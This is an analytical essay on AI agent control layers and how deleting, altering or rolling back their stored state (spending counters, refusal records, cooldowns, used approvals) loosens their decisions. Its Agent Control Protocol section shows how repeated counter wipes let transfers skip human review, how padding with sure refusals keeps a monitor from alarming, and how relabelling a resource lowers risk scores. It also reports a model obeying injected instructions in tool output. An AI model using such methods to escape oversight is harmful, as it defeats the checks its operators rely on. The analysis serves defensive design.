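# When the stored state behind an AI agent control layer is compromised: the residual risk, its mitigation and its disclosure

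## What a control layer for AI agents does and what it stores

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, programs that send e-mail, query databases, run code or move money. The model chooses each tool and its arguments as it works, so the people who deploy it cannot list its actions in advance. A control layer is software between the agent and the systems it acts on. It allows each proposed action, refuses it, or escalates it to a person. Many of its rules depend on what the agent did earlier, so the layer records how much the agent has spent today, how many of its requests have been refused, and which approvals the agent has used up. Anyone who can delete or rewrite those records can change the layer's decisions even while its program runs as designed.

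### A payment from proposal to execution

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices. The company's rules cap payments at €5,000 each and €10,000 a day, prohibit payments to certain accounts, and require a manager's approval for any supplier the company has not paid before. The agent reads an invoice for €4,000 from a new supplier and produces a tool call, a structured message with the name of the payment tool, the amount and the account number.

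The control layer intercepts the message before it reaches the bank and hands it to the decision program, the part of the layer that decides whether to allow it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes such a program's work as a cycle. The program holds the call, computes what the recorded state would become if the call went ahead, and tests that projected state against the policy. If the test succeeds, the tool runs and the program saves the new state. Otherwise, the program blocks the call and discards the projected state.

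The program first needs keys to establish who sent the message. The agent's software holds a private key, which is a secret number, and the control layer holds the matching public key. A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but it can't feasibly be produced without the private key. According to the *digital signature* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, a signature provides proof of origin, proof that the data are unchanged, and protection against the signer later denying having signed.

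Signing software usually signs a hash of the message, a short, fixed-length value computed from the entire message. According to NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* entry, it must be infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen hash, or two inputs with the same hash. If someone changes €4,000 to €40,000 in transit, the hash changes and the signature check fails.

The decision program then reads the policy, the written rules. The amount is under €5,000 and the account is not on the barred list. The remaining rules need the state backend, the database that holds the agent's history. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar step, in which the monitor queries its rules using facts about the action, the requester's authenticated identity and a synchronized record of the system's execution. In this example, the backend shows €3,000 of payments since midnight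 and no earlier payment to this supplier. It also shows no active cooldown, a period after repeated refusals when the program refuses every request. The program escalates the payment to a manager, who approves it, and the backend stores an approval for this exact payment. When the agent proposes the payment again, the program marks the approval as used, raises the day's total to €7,000 and releases the call to the bank. It also writes an entry in the audit log, the record of past decisions that the company keeps as evidence.

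Designs differ in when they update the stored state. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents, deducts from the allowance before the tool runs and does not refund it if the tool fails. A bank timeout therefore uses up part of the agent's allowance, but a payment that may have gone through is still counted. In the cycle described above, a blocked call leaves the state unchanged. In *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), each refusal instead raises a count that is used in later decisions.

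### Rules with memory and without

A program that checks only the current request must give the same answer to identical requests. This works for some rules, but others also need stored state. For example, the first and second uses of a single-use approval can be identical bit for bit, so the program can only tell them apart if it has a record of the first. Revocation also needs a record, because the signature on a withdrawn credential remains mathematically valid and the withdrawal appears only in a separate list.

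| Rule | What the decision program consults | Effect of deleting the history |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban on an account | The policy | None |
| Signature check | The public key | None |
| Expiry date | The credential and a clock | None |
| Daily budget | The running total | The agent can spend the whole budget again |
| Rate limit | Times of recent requests | The agent starts with a fresh allowance |
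| Cooldown | The time at which it ends | A blocked agent resumes at once |
| Single-use approval | The mark that someone used it | The approval works again |
| Revocation | The list of withdrawn credentials | A withdrawn credential works again |

The policy, the keys and the clock also need protection. But only an administrator changes the policy and keys, whereas a running total changes with every payment.

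Deleting a record does not always favour the agent. Deleting an unused approval, for example, only blocks a payment that a manager had accepted. Deleting records that restrict the agent is more dangerous, because the decision program cannot distinguish an agent that has never been refused from one whose refusals someone has erased. A careful layer fails closed, meaning that it refuses actions when it cannot verify what it needs, but this does little to prevent the problem. The layer will refuse an action if the database does not respond, but may allow it if the database returns an empty table, since the program has no indication that records are missing.

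*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, separates checks on single calls from history-based checks, and notes that the latter cover only the calls the monitor observes. For some rules even a complete history of one agent is too little. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write a rule as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

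whose output is the probability that the proposed step breaks the rule. *A* is the agent with its registered details, *P* the path of steps it has taken so far, *s** the step it now proposes, and Σ a ledger of facts about all the organisation's agents. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Of the eight sample rules in the paper, three depend on *A* alone and can run before the task starts, for example the rule that an agent may work only during permitted hours. The other five need the path, and two of those need the ledger as well.

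The clearer example is an information barrier in a financial institution, which must keep staff who know of a pending deal apart from its traders. One agent works on the advisory side and another on the trading side. When an agent reads deal data, the control layer writes a tag into Σ. If that agent later proposes a step that involves the other side of the barrier, the rule returns 1 and the layer can block the step. One agent's path is not enough to apply the rule, because restricted information can reach the agent through another agent's reply, and the path does not show what that other agent had read. Kaptein and colleagues also require the rule to be deterministic, so that an auditor can reproduce every decision. Removing the tag from Σ therefore changes the result from 1 to 0 for the same agent and the same step.

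### The reference monitor

Programs of this kind are usually judged against the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what the user behind it may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force worried most about malicious users, who have legitimate access and write programs to take over the operating system. The study requires the mechanism to be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The current US federal catalogue includes a control with the same three requirements, reproduced on CSF Tools' *AC-25* page.

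"Always invoked" means that the agent cannot bypass the check. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), an audit of agents against Anderson's criteria, describes three command-line agents that check file paths in one tool but not in another. If the file tool refuses a write, the agent can still make it through the shell. The payment example has the same weakness if the agent's machine also holds the bank password.

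A mechanism must be small enough to examine, or nobody can vouch for it. Anderson's example of one that was too large was GCOS III, an operating system that had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software. Shivakumar and colleagues partly meet this requirement. Their decision core has computer-checked proofs, but the proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls along, so that code has to be trusted.

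Anderson considered the need for tamperproofing obvious, since tampering destroys the validity of the mechanism, and gave it one sentence. It is less clear what counts as part of the mechanism. *Ring-0 by Default* takes "tamperproof" to mean that the things the monitor governs cannot modify it. A control layer then passes if the agent has no way to change it, regardless of what the company's database administrator can change. The federal control defines the property more broadly, as preventing determined adversaries from compromising the *functioning* of the mechanism.

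The broader reading is the right one for a control layer with memory. Each decision depends on the program, the policy and the stored state, and a change to any of them can change the decision. This was already true in 1972, when someone could have given a user forbidden access by editing the list of authorised references, without altering the program. Anderson assumed physical security and sound procedures for the system and its file media, and placed them outside the concept. That worked for a computer in a guarded building, but the state backend of a control layer is often a separate database on a network, with its own administrators, backups and maintenance scripts. It must also keep accepting new values, so its owners cannot sign it once and lock it, as they can with a program.

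The execution environment is the machine, operating system, program and configuration that run the control layer. A privileged operator is any person, program or intruder, honest or not, with administrative rights over that environment or the state backend. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly and stay uncompromised for a guarantee to hold. Once the guarantee depends on stored history, the trusted computing base includes the database server, its host, its backups and its privileged operators, unless some further protection removes them. This conflicts with the requirement to keep the trusted computing base small, because a general-purpose database is far larger than a decision program.

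A tamper-resistant store prevents changes to its data or makes them hard. A tamper-evident store gives weaker protection because, like a seal on an envelope, it lets people detect a change afterwards but does not stop it.

### How to read a conditional guarantee

Control layers usually come with guarantees of the form "if the storage is intact, then the agent cannot exceed its budget". For example, let *B* be the daily budget, *c* the stored total of the day's spending and *p* the proposed payment. The program allows the payment only if *c* + *p* ≤ *B*, and then replaces *c* with *c* + *p*. If *c* starts the day at zero and only the program changes it, then *c* always equals the true amount spent, which therefore never exceeds *B*.

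If a privileged operator resets *c* to zero after the agent has spent €9,000, the agent can spend another €10,000, for a total of €19,000, without any decision breaking the rule. With *k* resets in a day, the limit rises to (*k* + 1) × *B*. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which applies only while its condition holds.

Stored state is intact only if it is also current. A rollback replaces the present state with an older version that was once valid, such as a morning backup in which *c* is €2,000. The agent can then spend another €8,000, which brings the true total to €17,000. Checking the signature on the stored value does not detect the rollback, because the old value also has a valid signature.

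Such a condition can also fail without tampering, when two payments are checked at the same time. Suppose the total stands at €3,000 and two payments of €4,000 arrive together. If both checks read the total before either updates it, both payments pass and the agent's spending reaches €11,000. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore assume in their proofs that calls are handled one at a time, and Fernandez assumes a database that keeps simultaneous decisions from interleaving. Kaptein and colleagues describe an implementation whose copies of the ledger may briefly differ, and they concede that it can miss violations when many agents act at once.

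How likely the "if" is to hold depends on who can write to the storage and what safeguards restrict them. A proof of the whole "if … then" sentence doesn't establish that likelihood, even if a computer has checked the proof. NIST's *residual risk* entry defines the term as the portion of risk that remains after security measures. If a deployment has no protection against its own privileged operators, the chance that one of them alters the state is residual risk, however thoroughly someone has verified the decision program.

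### Enforcement state and the audit log

The enforcement state is the set of stored values that change a decision, such as the day's total, the refusal count or the end of a cooldown. It can be very small. Kaptein and colleagues replace the full path with a few values that the layer updates at each step, including the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. Their audit trail is much larger because it records the agent, its path, the ledger, the proposed action, the score and the outcome for every step.

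If someone deletes the audit log but leaves the enforcement state intact, the agent stays within its budget, but the company can no longer show that it did. Resetting the enforcement state lets the agent overspend immediately, although an auditor who adds up the payments in an intact log will find the discrepancy. Protecting the log therefore protects the budget only if the decision program checks its counters against the log before it acts.

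The field uses similar terms for enforcement state and records of decisions. The "ledger" of Kaptein and colleagues is enforcement state, whereas the "audit ledger" in Fernandez's protocol is a signed record of decisions. Some designs use one record for both purposes. The decision program counts past entries in the log instead of keeping a separate total, so deleting entries lifts the restriction and removes the evidence in a single step.

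## What happens to the Agent Control Protocol when its history is deleted

The Agent Control Protocol assigns a risk score to every action an agent proposes, based partly on what the agent did in the last minute, the last five minutes and the last day. Fernandez, of the company TraslaIA, published version 1.30 in April 2026 as a draft standard, with a working implementation in Go. He measured how much the stored history adds to the protocol's decisions. He also wrote that the guarantees collapse if a privileged operator deletes the history, but none of his experiments deletes it. The scoring rules are exact enough to work out the effects of deletion by hand.

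### How the protocol scores a request

For an agent *a* at time *t*, the protocol defines the state

S_a(t) = (denial_count, pattern_count, cooldown_until, ledger_entries).

The denial count is the number of recent refusals. The pattern count is a set of counters, one for each pair of capability and resource. A capability is a type of action, such as a financial transfer, and a resource is the thing it acts on, such as an account. The cooldown value is the time when the cooldown ends, or blank if none is running. The ledger entries are records of earlier decisions.

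When a request arrives, the program adds up five terms and caps the result at 100:

RS = min(100, B + F_res + F_ctx + F_hist + F_anom).

*B* depends on the capability and is 0 for reading data, 35 for a transfer and 60 for an administrative action. F_res depends on the resource, with 0 for a public one, 15 for a sensitive one and 45 for a restricted one. F_ctx covers circumstances, for example 20 points for a request from outside the company's network. F_hist covers warning flags about the agent's past, which most of the experiments leave off. F_anom comes from the stored counts, through three rules:

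- The rate rule adds 20 points if the agent has made more than ten requests for the same capability and resource in the last 60 seconds.
- The refusal rule adds 15 points if the protocol has refused the agent at least three times in the last 24 hours.
- The repetition rule adds 15 points if the agent has made at least three requests for the same capability and resource in the last five minutes.

At the standard setting, an action that scores below 40 runs, one that scores from 40 to 69 waits for a person, and one that scores 70 or more is refused. A third refusal within ten minutes starts a five-minute cooldown, during which the program does not compute scores.

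The protocol's execution contract, the fixed sequence that every implementation must follow, requires the program to score each request against the stored counts before adding the request to them. The *n*th request is therefore scored against *n* − 1 earlier ones, and the repetition rule first applies to the fourth request.

### What the history adds

In Experiment 1, an agent tried to hide bad requests among good ones. Its 500 requests alternated between transfers to a restricted resource, which score 80, and reads of public data, which score 0. The protocol refused the first, third and fifth requests, started a cooldown, and blocked the remaining 495, including the harmless reads. Approvals never reduce the refusal count, so an agent cannot offset its refusals by making harmless requests in between.

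Experiment 6 isolates the effect of the history. One agent requests 500 transfers to a public resource, each of which scores an acceptable 35 on its own. Fernandez also ran the same scoring code with a substitute data source that returns zero for every query about the past. This stateless version approved all 500. With its history, the protocol approved 2, sent 8 to a person, refused 3 on their score and blocked 487 through the cooldown. *Agent Control Protocol (ACP) v1.30* (2026), the public record of this version of the protocol, lists the comparison first among its key results.

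However, Experiment 6 does not follow the execution contract. It adds each request to the counts before scoring it, so the third request already counts as a third repetition. If it scored each request first, as the contract prescribes, the first three transfers would pass with a score of 35 and the next eight would go to a person with a score of 50. The next three would fail at 70, and the cooldown would block the other 486. The one extra approval hardly affects the comparison with the stateless version, but it means that an agent gets back an allowance of three transfers instead of two when someone deletes its history.

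All 500 requests in the experiment also carry the same timestamp, so none of them gets old enough to drop out of the counts. In ordinary use, an agent could make three such transfers every five minutes, or about 36 an hour, without ever triggering the repetition rule. It could also spread its transfers over many accounts, since each account has its own counter. The protocol limits how fast an agent can repeat itself, but it has no rule here about the total.

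The count of refusals lasts longer than the other counts, as Experiment 12 shows. An agent with four tools first does a mix of ordinary tasks. One transfer to a restricted resource is refused, and two administrative audits, which score 60 points each, are referred to a person. A minute later, an attacker's instructions, planted in data the agent reads, make it attempt a series of transfers. Two more refusals start the cooldown, which blocks the remaining six requests of that phase. An hour later, the agent repeats its ordinary tasks. The cooldown is over, but the three refusals still add 15 points to every request, so the audits now score 75 and are refused. Low-risk reads still pass. Fernandez points out that a stateless engine would have returned to its old scores at once.

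### Wiping the counters

The calculation below applies the paper's rules and default settings to a privileged operator who can write to the state backend. The paper does not include this calculation.

Take the transfer to a public resource from Experiment 6. The first three requests run at 35 points. If nobody interferes, the fourth scores 50 and goes to a person. Now suppose the operator deletes the counter after the third transfer. The program looks up the agent's past, finds nothing, and scores the fourth request at 35. The same happens after every later wipe, so with *w* wipes the agent gets

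3 × (*w* + 1)

transfers without any human review. After 166 wipes all 500 requests have gone through, which is the result of the stateless version. The operator has done from outside what the substitute data source did in the experiment, and the decision program has run correctly throughout. The protocol is designed to fail closed, but an empty counter does not count as a failure.

A partial wipe has less effect than a full one. Suppose the agent has made 14 transfers within a minute, the last three have failed, and the cooldown is running. The result of its next transfer depends on which records the operator deletes.

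| Records deleted | Score of the next transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not computed | Refused until the cooldown ends |
| Cooldown time | 85 | Refused, and a new cooldown starts |
| Cooldown time and refusal records | 70 | Refused |
| Cooldown time and request counts | 50 | Goes to a person |
| All three | 35 | Runs |

If the agent stops for six minutes, the cooldown ends and the request counts expire, so the score falls to 50 without any deletion. Only the refusal records keep it there for the rest of the day. Deleting them therefore gets the agent a score below 50 that it would otherwise wait 24 hours for, whereas deleting the request counts mainly saves it a short wait.

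Rolling the history back has much the same effect as deleting it. The rules use only recent entries, so restoring a copy of the request counts that is more than five minutes old is equivalent to deleting them, since every entry in the copy has expired. For refusal records the limit is 24 hours. Both kinds of loss can happen without an attacker. The implementation's simplest state backend keeps everything in the program's own memory, so restarting the program erases the whole history. Fernandez recommends that backend only for development and testing. He also warns that if a deployment keeps several copies of its database, two decision programs may read different histories. A copy that lags behind has the effect of a small rollback until it catches up.

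Experiment 13 measured how much a group of agents can do together if each has its own counters. Under stricter settings than the default, every agent got exactly two approvals before the protocol escalated its third request, so *N* agents got 2*N*. Fernandez concludes that coordination gives a group no more than proportional gains. However, this bound is based on the number of agents, and wiping an agent's counters makes it equivalent to a new agent. Under those settings, one agent with nine wipes gets the same 20 approvals as ten agents.

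Two features of the protocol might limit the damage. The first is a possible penalty for agents with no history. In Experiment 5, a new agent with a "no history" flag scores 55 for a transfer to a sensitive resource, five points more than the same transfer scores elsewhere in the paper. If the flag accounts for the difference and the program set it whenever the store was empty, a public transfer by an agent whose history was deleted would score exactly 40 and go to a person. But the agent in Experiment 6 also starts with an empty store and scores 35, so the program apparently does not set the flag by itself.

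The other feature is a monitor that tracks the Boundary Activation Rate, the share of recent decisions that were refusals or escalations. It keeps its own list of the last 40 or so decisions, separate from the state backend, and raises an alarm if the rate drops below 0.10. Fernandez built it for deployments in which an earlier filter removes every risky request, so that the protocol approves everything it receives and nobody notices. In Experiment 9 he removed risky requests gradually over five batches. The rate fell from 0.70 to zero, and the monitor gave its first warning in the second batch.

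Such a monitor would flag the 500 wiped transfers, because all of them are approvals. It only raises alerts, so it would not stop them, and an operator who knows about it can avoid the alarm. If, for every seven transfers, the agent also makes one request that is sure to be refused, the rate stays at 0.125. Wiping the refusal records prevents the refusals from adding up to a cooldown. An operator who controls the program's memory can also reset the monitor.

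A deployment would pass the protocol's health check even if someone had just deleted its history. The check lets outsiders send the server hypothetical requests and see how the program would decide them, to confirm that the deployment can still refuse. Over the network, the server accepts hypothetical requests with a riskier action, resource or set of warning flags, but not ones that depend on accumulated history.

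### Refusals that survive a wipe, and false records

A transfer to a restricted resource scores 35 + 45 = 80 without any history, so the protocol still refuses it after the counters are deleted. Fernandez demonstrates this rule with DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small open language model that had a weather tool and a transfer tool. The weather reports contained planted instructions to send 9,999 to an attacker's account. The model followed them twice, and the protocol refused both transfers. It also refused a legitimate transfer of $50 to a savings account, because the score doesn't depend on the amount or the recipient. This third refusal started the cooldown.

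If the history had been wiped between the turns, the ban on the transfer would still have blocked all three attempts, but the protocol would not have imposed a cooldown. The attacker could have kept trying indefinitely and kept using the agent's other tools.

Someone who can change the program or its settings can get around the ban. In the sample code that connects the protocol to agent frameworks, the wrapper around each tool has a setting for the resource's class, which it sends with the request. Changing that setting from "restricted" to "public" lowers the score from 80 to 35, and the transfer runs. An operator could also raise the threshold for refusal, or replace the decision program with one that approves everything. Fernandez advises deployers to pin a hash of the policy in the agent's credentials, so that a changed policy no longer matches. This helps as long as the program that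 checks the hash has not been changed.

Someone who can add records can also use the protocol against an honest agent. Three false records of refusals add 15 points to the score of every request the agent makes for a day. An ordinary transfer then scores 50 and waits for a person, while an administrative audit's score rises from 60 to 75 and the request is refused. If the false records are less than ten minutes old, that refusal also starts a cooldown that blocks the agent for five minutes. Writing a distant date into the cooldown field is simpler and blocks the agent until that date. A business that relies on the agent would see its payments stop, although every decision would appear to follow the rules.

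The table sets out the main stored items, with the default settings. The effects are again deductions from the rules.

| Stored item | Guarantee it supports | Effect of deletion | Effect of alteration | Effect of rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request counts | A fourth identical transfer within five minutes goes to a person | Three more transfers run without review | Higher counts hold up an honest agent | Same as deletion if the copy is over five minutes old |
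| Refusal records | Three refusals in ten minutes start a cooldown and raise scores for a day | The agent can keep trying, and borderline actions go back to human review | False refusals can lock out an honest agent | Refusals since the copy disappear |
| Cooldown time | A blocked agent stays blocked for five minutes | The block ends, though other records may keep the score high | A distant date blocks the agent indefinitely | The block ends if the copy is older than the cooldown |
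| Mark on a used execution token | Each approval runs once | The token works again until it expires | A false mark blocks an approved action | Tokens used since the copy work again until they expire |
| Revocation status | A withdrawn credential stays withdrawn | The credential fails | Changing "revoked" to "active" restores it | Credentials withdrawn since the copy work again |
| Audit ledger | Outsiders can check past decisions | The evidence is gone, but scores do not change | The chain of hashes no longer matches | Recent decisions are missing from the evidence |

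Revocation is the exception in the deletion column. The protocol forbids an implementation to treat a credential as active if it cannot find the credential's record, so a missing record leads to refusal. A missing counter record, however, counts as a clean history. The counters could work like revocation if registering an agent stored explicit zeros and the program refused any agent without them. Deleting the counters would then block the agent, but an operator could still get around this by writing the zeros back by hand or restoring an old copy.

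### What the paper claims about its storage

Fernandez describes three possible attackers, who differ in how much they know. The weakest sees only the decisions, a stronger one also knows the scoring formula, and the strongest can read the entire stored state as it changes. He places the strongest outside the protocol's threat model, the list of attackers it is meant to withstand. None of the three can write to the state. Section 19.2 lists the components that the attacker cannot modify, including a state backend that is "append-only and tamper-resistant".

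Section 19.3 then lists the security properties that the protocol enforces under this model. One is history integrity, which means that nobody can modify or remove past decisions. This restates the assumption of section 19.2, and the protocol has no mechanism to stop a database administrator from running a delete command. A reader who starts with the list of properties could mistake the assumption for something the protocol achieves.

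For support, the section cites the append-only audit ledger and a formal model. The model uses TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps that lead from one to the next. A program called TLC then explores the states that can arise within set limits and looks for one that breaks a required property. In the basic version, the whole state is a list of decisions that starts empty. The only step is to evaluate a request and append the result. The append-only property requires that in every step

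Len(ledger′) ≥ Len(ledger), and ledger′[i] = ledger[i] for every existing entry i,

where ledger′ is the list after the step. Since the only step adds an entry at the end, the property holds by construction. If the model had a second step that empties the list, the property would fail as soon as the list held one entry.

The other checks in the basic model would not detect a deletion either. One requires every approved entry to have a score of 39 or less, and another requires equal requests to have equal scores. An empty list satisfies both because it has no entries to break them. Fernandez says a further check encodes tamper-evidence, but it only requires each entry to contain one of the three possible decisions and a score that is not negative, so a forged entry can pass it.

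An extended model adds the counters, the cooldown and the passage of time. It has 11 properties that must hold in every state and four about how events unfold over time. In the largest run, with two agents, TLC found no violation of the 11 in 4,294,930,695 distinct states before the computer's disk filled up. The most relevant result comes from a smaller run with one agent, which showed that an agent that keeps repeating itself cannot be admitted forever. Fernandez argues that this holds beyond the limits of the run because the request count never goes down, so every request is refused once the count passes the threshold. The argument does not cover a wipe, which lowers the count. The model also refuses every request above the threshold whatever its score, while the scoring formula does not. Under the formula, an agent with no refusals that repeatedly reads public data never scores more than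 35, which counts as approved.

The model checking does support the narrower claim that, in the explored cases, no sequence of requests by the agents themselves removes a decision from the record or gets past a running cooldown. This agrees with Experiment 1, and it matters because the protocol is there to control the agents. Fernandez avoids the phrase "formally verified" and describes the work as model checking of selected properties under stated assumptions, one of which is that state updates are consistent.

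Section 19.5, on limitations, considers what happens without the tamper-resistant storage that section 19.2 assumes. If someone compromises the state backend, for example a privileged operator who deletes history, "the governance guarantees collapse". The paper calls this a declared residual risk and not a design oversight, although its earlier list of declared residual risks omits it. For high-assurance environments, the paper recommends tamper-evident storage, which is weaker than tamper-resistant storage.

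The protocol's audit ledger is tamper-evident, since each event includes a hash of the one before. But Fernandez states that the ledger provides evidence, not enforcement, so it does not stop the transfers that follow a wipe of the counters. An auditor who recalculated the scores would find that a fourth transfer within five minutes was scored at 35 points when the rules require 50. The recommendation in section 19.5 refers to a further specification, still being planned, that would make the state backend tamper-evident too.

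The paper also lists 12 behaviours that make an implementation non-conforming, including modifying or deleting events in the audit ledger and silencing the detection of corruption. These requirements apply to software, so a certified program can meet all of them while its database administrator deletes rows with a different tool.

Deleting state is also a normal part of running the protocol. Version 2.0 of the scoring rules counted all of an agent's requests together, so in Experiment 7 eleven harmless reads raised the score of an unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, and the protocol wrongly refused it. Version 3.0 counts requests separately for each capability and resource. The migration guide recommends, as an optional step, that deployers flush the old anomaly counters, because the leftover entries take up storage. If the flush covers only the old request counts, little is lost, since they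 expire within minutes. If it also covers refusal records, every agent loses up to a day of history. An administrator who follows the guide uses the same kind of command as one who wants to free a blocked agent, so an observer can't tell from the command alone why it was run.

### Approvals that should work only once

When the Agent Control Protocol approves an action, it issues an execution token, a short-lived credential that allows that action once. Like any single-use approval, the token works again if someone deletes the record of its use.

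*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the record survives and the payment still happens twice. A user confirms one transfer of $500. The control layer issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the money has moved, so it requests the transfer again. If the layer records only which tokens have been used, and not that the user's confirmation has been used, it issues a new token for the same transfer. The user then pays $1,000, even though each token was used only once.

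Xu and colleagues tested how often agents do this by giving models from three families 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of unclear outcome and three repetitions, or 10,152 runs in total. In 39.8% of runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. These repeats occurred without an attacker, so a control layer has to be designed to handle repeated requests in normal operation.

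Xu and colleagues' remedy is a durable record for each confirmation. It identifies the exact action, when the user confirmed it, and how many times it may run. The database allows only one such record per action and confirmation, so a repeated request returns the existing record with its remaining uses. Each permitted use moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the call to the bank, and to "committed" after the bank's receipt. They built this in two forms, one that gives the agent's software a signed copy of the record and one that keeps everything on the server. Neither form allowed a duplicate in any of the 282 test actions, whereas a layer that tracked only token numbers issued a new token for every repeated request. Because the two forms did equally well, they attribute the protection to the stored state rather than the token's design.

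Like Fernandez's guarantee, the one Xu and colleagues prove is conditional on a durable ledger that never rolls back. They class a rollback as a failure of the trusted computing base. They killed and restarted the software in 12,000 trials, at 12 different points in the process, without producing a double payment. Those trials show that the record survives a crash, but they do not cover deletion of the record by an operator.

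Under this design, such an operator could delete the record of the $500 transfer, leaving nothing in the database that conflicts with a new transfer. The user's confirmation is genuine and its signature is still valid, so when the agent asks again, the layer creates a new record with a full budget and sends a second transfer to the bank.

The bank may still catch a repeated payment. With every call, the layer sends an idempotency key, a value that stays the same when it retries the same payment, so that the bank can return the earlier result instead of paying again. The layer computes this key from the record's identifier. If the operator restores a backup from the moment between the approval and the payment, the old record comes back with its old identifier, the layer computes the old key, and a bank that has kept the key does not pay twice. If the operator deletes the record completely,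 the new record may have a new identifier, in which case the bank receives a new key and pays again. The outcome depends on how the software generates identifiers and on how long the bank keeps the keys in its own records, which the operator cannot reach.

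## Who can alter the stored state, and cases in which it happened

A person or program needs write access to the state backend to delete or change a control layer's history, and in most deployments several have it. An administrator with a grudge could misuse that access. A stolen password gives a stranger the same access, and a bug in the database or the control layer can give it to someone who should have none. A clean-up job or a restored backup can remove records without anyone intending harm. The agent itself may also hold a password that works on the database.

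How much each of them can change depends on where the company keeps each component. The table applies to a company that keeps the decision program and its policy on one machine, and the counters and the audit log in a shared database on another.

| Route | Rights it needs | Program and policy | Counters | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious database administrator | Administrative account on the database | No | Yes | Yes |
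| Malicious machine administrator | Administrative account on the program's machine | Yes | Yes, with the program's database password | Yes, with the same password |
| Stolen credentials | A working copy of an administrator's password or key | Whatever the owner can reach | Whatever the owner can reach | Whatever the owner can reach |
| Flaw in the database software | A network connection, and for some flaws an ordinary account | No | Yes | Yes |
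| Flaw in the control layer | The ability to send it requests | Yes, if the flaw gives full control | Yes | Yes |
| Restored backup | Only those of the staff who restore it | No | Changes since the backup disappear | Entries since the backup disappear |
| Failover to a standby database | None, because it is automatic | No | The latest changes may disappear | The latest entries may disappear |
| Routine maintenance | Those of the clean-up job or administrator | During updates | Yes | Yes |
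| Agent with credentials | Whatever its credentials permit | If they work on the program's machine | If they work on the database | If they work on the database |

Who can alter the log depends on where the company stores it and what each account is allowed to do. If the company moves the log to a second database with different administrators, the first database's administrator can no longer access it. If the program's account can only add entries to the log, someone who takes over the program's machine can write false entries but cannot use that account to delete old ones.

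### How far one compromised component reaches

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what an attacker can do from inside SAGA, a system that decides which AI agents may contact each other. Each agent's owner sets a contact policy that includes a limit on the number of contacts, and a central service called the Provider counts contacts to enforce that limit. The Provider consists of a protocol manager that handles messages, an access control engine that decides whether to allow each contact, and a database.

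Laws and colleagues sorted attacks into six categories, which include leaking private data, blocking a legitimate user and letting agents make contact against the policy. An attacker who controls the protocol manager can carry out all six. Control of the database allows five of them, all except admitting users without checking who they are, and control of the access control engine allows only two.

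This count gives every category equal weight, although letting a forbidden contact through may well do more harm than leaking an e-mail address. Still, an operator who protects only the part that makes the decisions remains exposed to most of the attacks. A compromised database can alter an update, drop it, or return an old or invented value. It can also silently discard an owner's request to revoke an agent, so the agent keeps its access.

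Replacing the compromised part does not always repair the damage. SAGA allows one registration per person, so a corrupted record can keep its victim locked out even after the operator installs a clean system. Laws and colleagues carried out several of these attacks in their own tests, not against a live deployment.

### Administrators who misuse their access

On 18 February 2025 Opexus, a Washington company that supplies record-keeping software to more than 45 US federal agencies, dismissed two engineers, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in an online meeting. Both had served prison sentences for earlier computer crimes. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company had disabled Sohaib's Windows account and network connection by about 4:50 p.m., and his attempt to log in five minutes later failed. Muneeb's access still worked. At about 4:56 he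 blocked other users from a government database and deleted it. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs, and by 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases.

Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud in April 2026. The Justice Department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

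Opexus restored the databases of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, from a backup made on 14 February. The National Archives (2025) told the GSA in a letter that everything entered between the backup and the deletion was permanently lost, including requests under the Freedom of Information Act and the letters about them. Muneeb also deleted copies of the requested documents, but the originals survived because their custodians kept them in other systems. The tax authority, by contrast, reviewed its own databases and found no lost records, according to a second letter from the National Archives (2025).

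The GSA also lost its system audit logs. As the first row of the table suggests, an administrator with access to both the data and the log can delete the records and the evidence of the deletion. Prosecutors could still describe the events of that hour minute by minute, so some evidence must have survived elsewhere.

Early accounts understated the damage. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the breach, attributed 34 deleted databases to Muneeb, about a third of the number in the indictment, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). Opexus told customers it had no evidence that the brothers had taken sensitive customer information. But Mandiant found that Muneeb had copied 1,805 files to a USB drive, and an analysis by one of the affected agencies criticised Opexus for the contradiction.

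In an e-mail to dozens of federal employees that evening, Sohaib also claimed that everyone at the company used the same username and password for the databases. He had an obvious motive to embarrass Opexus, and the FBI later widened its investigation to look into his claims. If a company does share one administrative password, its log shows that someone used the account but not who.

The Opexus case shows that a single leftover account is enough to destroy records and logs within an hour. The deleted databases held case files and information requests, not the decision history of an AI control layer. None of the other incidents described here is a confirmed case of someone altering such a history either, and we cannot estimate from them how often it happens. Government staff noticed the Opexus deletions because their software stopped working. If someone clears a control layer's counters,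 the layer keeps running but becomes more permissive, so its owner could easily miss the change.

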